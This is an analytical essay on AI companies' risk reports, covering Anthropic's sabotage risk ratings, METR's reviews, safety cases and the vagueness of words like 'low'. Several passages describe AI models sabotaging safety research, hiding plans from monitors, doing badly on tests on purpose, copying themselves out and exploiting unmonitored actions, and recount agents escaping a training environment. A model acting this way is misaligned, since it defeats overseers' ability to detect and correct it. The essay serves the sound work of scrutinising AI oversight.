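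Dario Amodei had proposed slowing AI development instead of stopping it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Anthropic has promised to publish a policy proposal on evaluators by 15 December and one on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

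Slowing down is easier to agree on than a ban, and it lets researchers study each new model before they build the next. But taking two years instead of one over a dangerous step towards superintelligence makes it safer only if researchers learn how to control the result. MIRI doubts they would learn enough in time, and Amodei's proposal includes no point at which everyone would have to stop.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to proposing a ban. He wants companies to agree on common limits and not exceed them until researchers have better ways to monitor their models. He would base the limits partly on how accurately a model predicts text. Unlike a limit on calculations, a limit on accuracy would still work if training came to need fewer calculations. But a limit based only on prediction could miss abilities that a model gains later, when developers reward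 it for completing tasks.

The day after Pachocki's proposal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing and independent oversight, Business Standard reported. Outside oversight would help with Pachocki's plan, because a company that wants to continue has a reason to decide that its monitoring is good enough. Outside evaluators could also be wrong. If the staff who spoke to Axios are right, a sufficiently capable model might convince its monitors that they understood it when they didn't.

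## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Unless governments agree on a ban, developers will keep building more capable models, and the public will mostly depend on the developers' own reports of the danger. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. Each rates that risk, for example as "very low", and gives the argument for that rating. METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed several of the reports.

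### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

These reports resemble the safety cases that engineers write for oil platforms and nuclear plants. A safety case starts with a claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It then presents evidence and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. A careful writer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The table shows an invented case for an AI assistant that pays a small firm's bills.

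| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next year, the assistant will not pay any supplier more than £500 in a month without an employee's approval |
| Argument | It can pay only through the firm's bank, which asks an employee to approve every payment above £500 |
| Evidence | In a test, the bank held all 200 payments above £500 until somebody approved them |
| Defeaters | The assistant could pay a large bill in several parts, or employees could approve payments without reading them |

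Even if the bank's check worked perfectly, the claim would be false if the assistant paid a £2,000 bill in four parts. The firm could remove this defeater by asking the bank to limit the monthly total paid to each supplier. The firm can't be sure that employees will always read what they approve, so an honest safety case would include that as a remaining doubt.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases don't always prevent accidents. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

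In 2026 a group at the University of York argued that AI developers have learned too little from how older industries use safety cases. One clear difference is that engineers normally develop a safety case alongside the design, while the findings can still change it. Anthropic, by contrast, planned to publish its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after the model's launch, when outsiders could no longer influence the decision to release it.

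In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case would come early enough to stop the training, but it would be harder to write because the finished model wouldn't exist yet. Anthropic already has a milder form of this problem. It now reviews new models before its staff may use them widely, but most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

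Requiring a safety case also wouldn't make its assumptions true. OpenAI had a safety case for the training environment from which an agent reached the live internet on 20 September.

### Four ratings in ten months

The ratings in the table all concern harm that starts with a model's own actions, as opposed to somebody's misuse of it.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
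| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | "Low" |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's October report as practice, before the company's policy required such reports. Anthropic (2025) said the report's evidence gave strong reassurance against harms that would require the model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less reassurance against harms that a model could cause with a single action.

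In February, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might falsify safety research results so that people trust a more dangerous successor. Anthropic was mainly concerned with sabotage that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely.

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 2%, and sabotage would raise it to 3%. If the chance of sabotage is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of sabotage adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of the catastrophe. The "very low" rating leaves out the original 2%, so it would be a serious mistake to read it as Anthropic's view of the total danger from AI.

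The definition also changed. In February it included innocent mistakes that a model makes when the stakes are high, but by April Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) excluded "honest mistakes". Excluding a source of harm can only lower the risk being rated, so the risk may have risen more between February and April than the wording suggests.

The April rating also shows a weakness of describing risk levels in words. Anthropic believed the risk had risen, but kept the label "very low" and added that the risk was higher than before. A reader can't tell from this whether it rose by a tenth or tripled.

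### The argument from earlier models

In February Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 very probably had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. The company claimed that its usual training was unlikely to produce such goals, that its tests had found no sign of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It didn't consider any one of these claims sufficient alone. It added that the model would find it very hard to carry out an ambitious harmful plan under the company's monitoring.

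Much of the support came from experience with earlier models. Many people had used Opus 4.5 for important work without reporting warning signs of dangerous goals, and Opus 4.6 was similar in its training and abilities. This is reasonable evidence about a small step from one model to the next. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't show that all future models will be safe. Anthropic also noted that a model might behave well for months because it had decided it couldn't risk getting caught, which would undermine this evidence.

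Anthropic also checked whether its training rewarded models for seeking power. It had Opus 4.5 rate every training environment for this danger from 0 to 100. The check failed to run on a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18. But the result depends on the judgement of an earlier Anthropic model, and a weakness it shares with the newer model could go unnoticed.

Anthropic said it gave the argument from earlier models less weight by April, because the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the steps between previous releases. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". By August the company was heavily using a somewhat more capable model internally.

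### The August argument

Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally for the August report. It counted a model's computation as misaligned if the computation could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave.

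Anthropic then divided the risk into three parts. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists, such as a model's willingness to break rules to complete a difficult task. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it would appear in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The total is the sum

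R = R(known) + R(unknown, pervasive) + R(unknown, context-dependent)

and each part is a product of three factors:

R = P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists. H is the expected harm if it does. U is the unmitigated share, the fraction of that harm that monitoring, security and other safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic rated these factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Unmitigated share |
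|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm | Low, taken together with the probability | Low |

The formula is true by definition, so it can't show that the risk is small. It is useful because Anthropic has to state where it expects each part of the safety to come from. For known misalignment, the company relies on limited harm and working safeguards, since it has already seen the behaviour. For pervasive misalignment, it relies mostly on its belief that none exists.

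Anthropic analysed eight ways a model could help cause a catastrophe, including leaving hidden flaws in code for later models to exploit, copying itself to outside computers, and undermining decisions in a major government. To cover whatever the formula leaves out, it made two further claims: that these eight represent the danger well enough, and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

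### The claim that carries the others

Most of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine Anthropic's checks on it, for example by planning something harmful without revealing it in its written reasoning.

Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, and it treats this as evidence that there is little or none. That inference holds only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of it. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

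Invented figures show how much depends on it. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, that this would lead to a catastrophe one time in five if nothing stopped it, and that safeguards would prevent half of those catastrophes. The risk is then

0.005 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. Now suppose the model can hide its intentions well. The lack of warning signs would mean much less, so the chance of misalignment might be 5% instead of 0.5%. The monitors might also prevent nothing, which gives

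0.05 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.01

or 1%. The risk is 20 times higher because the same mistaken belief affected two of the three factors.

Anthropic's evidence is that its models did badly in tests of reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving incriminating facts out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions. A model that recognised the tests might have done badly on purpose. Even so, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, though he expects it to become less true as models improve.

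Monitoring inside the company is supposed to catch a model that does misbehave. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors can see them, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. Suppose the monitors examine a quarter of a model's risky actions and recognise half of the harmful ones they examine. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of 20 attempts is

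1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.5)^20 ≈ 0.93

but the probability of catching a single attempt is only 12.5%. The argument is therefore weakest for irreversible harms, where one attempt may be enough. It also weakens if the model can work out which actions the monitors don't examine, which Anthropic says is possible in principle.

Some monitoring results in thezvi's account are mixed. An automatic stage that selects cases for human reviewers cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. A METR employee who looked for weaknesses in the monitoring found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

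Anthropic's record also gives some reason to doubt the August argument, which depends on the company noticing misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic didn't notice its models' attacks on real organisations until it searched old records in July. Those attacks happened in test environments, though, while the August argument is mostly about use inside the company.

### What METR concluded

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the first report. Anthropic let METR's reviewers see an unredacted draft for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so they had a better basis for judgement than the public.

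METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but found some of the supporting claims weak. It found the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help. METR reviewed the public version of 11 February and then a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. Anthropic was therefore changing the report while METR was examining it, which is one of the benefits of outside review, although the model was already in use by then.

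METR was more critical of Anthropic's section on automated research. The risk is that models could speed up science, especially AI research, faster than governments and companies can cope with. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", without the qualification "but not negligible" that it attached to sabotage. It argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all the work research requires. The report has about 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated research.

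METR accepted that the risk was very low, but wrote in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) explained that the updated version was meant to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make.

These two findings are compatible, because a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is poor. METR had also seen material that Anthropic hadn't published. But a safety case is supposed to let readers check the reasoning themselves, and if the published argument is inadequate, they have to trust METR's judgement instead.

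The weak argument matters more as models improve, because "far from able" can support a rating of "very low" only while it remains true. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic saw signs that its models were improving faster at automated research. Anthropic was also "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. thezvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on one measure of how well a model could replace the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

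Outside review remains limited. Williams and Freund consider the risk reports valuable but point out that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic says that since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee it has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. The trust hadn't used that power for the August report, even though that was the one in which the rating rose. The August report includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as an outside reviewer of a report about Claude. Its review raised the useful concern that training may teach a model to do well in tests of its own alignment.

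### Objections to the August rating

Axios reported that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi thinks even "low" is too reassuring and leans towards "medium". He admits that the conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey" because nobody has strictly defined these words.

Some of his objections don't depend on the labels. One is that Anthropic rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment "low" but still thought its arguments probably supported a "very low" rating for the total risk, which can't be smaller than any of its parts.

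He also objects to relying on the list of eight pathways. Anthropic wrote the list and then explained why it had each item under control, so its success with those eight is little evidence that it could handle a danger it didn't think of. A fairer test would be whether its safeguards also work against dangers their designers didn't anticipate. The human-feedback platforms that ran without biological filters would have been such a test, and the company failed it.

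His third complaint is that the analysis concentrates on models that aim to do harm. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked, and the damage was largely a side effect. Anthropic's definition can include such behaviour, because a reasonable person would object to it regardless of the model's aim. But several of the eight pathways describe something closer to a deliberate plot.

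The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less useful than it looks. A model might be misaligned only when it believes nobody is testing it. That condition would count as narrow in the laboratory, but it would apply to most of the model's actual use.

thezvi is least convinced by the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If Anthropic had failed to notice a problem that affected nearly everything its model did, he argues, it probably wouldn't have prevented the harm either. This is a strong objection to that factor, though it affects the total only slightly if pervasive misalignment is as improbable as Anthropic believes. He agrees that it is very unlikely.

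After reading the arguments, he was slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected stronger ones. But he praised Anthropic for publishing alarming facts it could have withheld. If readers punished every such disclosure, companies would learn to write vaguer reports.

### When the argument itself is wrong

An estimate of a very small risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the chance of a mistake in such an argument can be far larger than the risk it estimates. They discussed the fear that a particle accelerator near Geneva might destroy the Earth, which physicists had argued was extraordinarily unlikely.

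Write A for "the argument is sound". The total probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

where P(harm | A) means the probability of harm if the argument is sound. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at 0.1%, there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%. The total is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059

or about 0.6%, nearly six times the developer's figure. About 85% of it comes from the chance of error.

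If the developer improved its safeguards until the same argument gave a risk of 0.01%, the total would fall only to about 0.51%. Halving the chance that the argument is wrong would reduce the total to about 0.35%. The developer would therefore gain more by paying a hostile reviewer to look for mistakes than by making its favourable estimate ten times smaller.

Mistakes of this kind can remain even after careful calculation. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had assumed that one form of the lithium in it would barely react, an error that checking their arithmetic wouldn't have revealed.

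Both the 10% and the 5% are hard to estimate. The 5% should be roughly what a well-informed person would believe without the argument. The 10% should ideally come from how often similar arguments have failed. At least two failed in 2026: Anthropic's February assessment of biological risk, which overlooked the human-feedback platforms, and OpenAI's safety case for the environment that leaked in September. Outsiders don't know how many other such arguments the companies wrote, so they can't calculate a failure rate. But these failures make a chance of error well below 1% hard to believe.

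Several independent arguments for the same conclusion would help, since all of them would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Anthropic's August claims don't give much such protection, because so many of them depend on the models lacking covert capabilities.

Anthropic made a similar correction, using words instead of figures. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. thezvi agreed with the change. Without figures, though, nobody can tell whether it was large enough.

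### How readers understand "low"

Anthropic describes its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but they give their overall ratings in words, and these overlap. In the February summary, Anthropic rated one risk "very low", two "very low but not negligible", and the risk of new kinds of chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It then described all four risks as "low".

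People give such words very different meanings. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who worked for the US Central Intelligence Agency, recalled that he and his colleagues had agreed in 1951 to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers outside an organisation can misunderstand a writer even more than those inside it. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) asked patients how likely they were to suffer side effects from their cholesterol medicine. Those who read that inflammation of the pancreas was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, when the actual figure was 0.04%. Patients who read the figure instead guessed about 2%, which was still much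 too high.

In that case the word frightened people more than it should have, but a developer's "very low" could mislead in either direction. One reader may take it to mean one in a million, and another may take it to mean 5%, since a weather forecaster would also call a 5% chance of rain very low. A 5% chance would be intolerable for an event that could kill millions of people.

"Cannot rule out" is even vaguer, because it sets no upper limit on the probability. A careful person can't rule out a one-in-a-billion risk or an almost certain one. OpenAI applied the phrase to Astra's hacking ability less than a month before it classified the model as Critical. The phrase is useful as a reason to apply stricter controls before the evidence is complete, which is how OpenAI used it, but it gives almost no information about how likely the danger is.

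The main objection to giving numbers is that nobody knows the right ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together. AI has changed so much since then that neither figure is a good guide today.

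Anthropic has the same problem internally. It admits in its August report that it has no consensus on how likely automated research is to have the most serious effects. A single word hides that disagreement, as a single precise figure would, but a range would show it. If some of Anthropic's researchers put the probability at 0.5% and others at 10%, the public should know that, even if both groups would accept the word "low". Likewise, without figures from the tournament, nobody would have known that the experts put the risk about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

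### Rewriting "the risk is very low"

Suppose an invented company announces: "We judge the risk of a catastrophe from our models to be very low." A more honest version might read:

> From 1 January to 30 June, we estimate a chance of about 0.6% that version 5 of our model will cause 50 or more deaths by acting against its instructions. This covers use by our staff and by customers on our own service, but not deliberate misuse or stolen copies. Our safety argument puts the chance at 0.1%, but we think there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case we would expect a risk of about 5%. These figures are judgements, not measurements. The argument depends mainly on the model being unable to hide its plans from our monitors. We have tested this, but the model may have recognised the tests. An outside reviewer who saw all our evidence thinks the chance that our argument is wrong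 is closer to 20%. We will withdraw the estimate if we find any serious incident that the monitors missed, and we will shut the model down if the estimated risk rises above 1%.

This is longer and much less comforting, and the company's lawyers would probably dislike it. But a reader can now find the weakest assumption, and can see which event would prove the company wrong. The reader can also work out what the reviewer's doubt implies. With a 20% chance of error, the total is

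0.001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0108

or about 1.1%, which is above the level at which the company has promised to shut the model down. The company and its reviewer could both have signed the original sentence without discovering that they disagreed about whether the model should be running.
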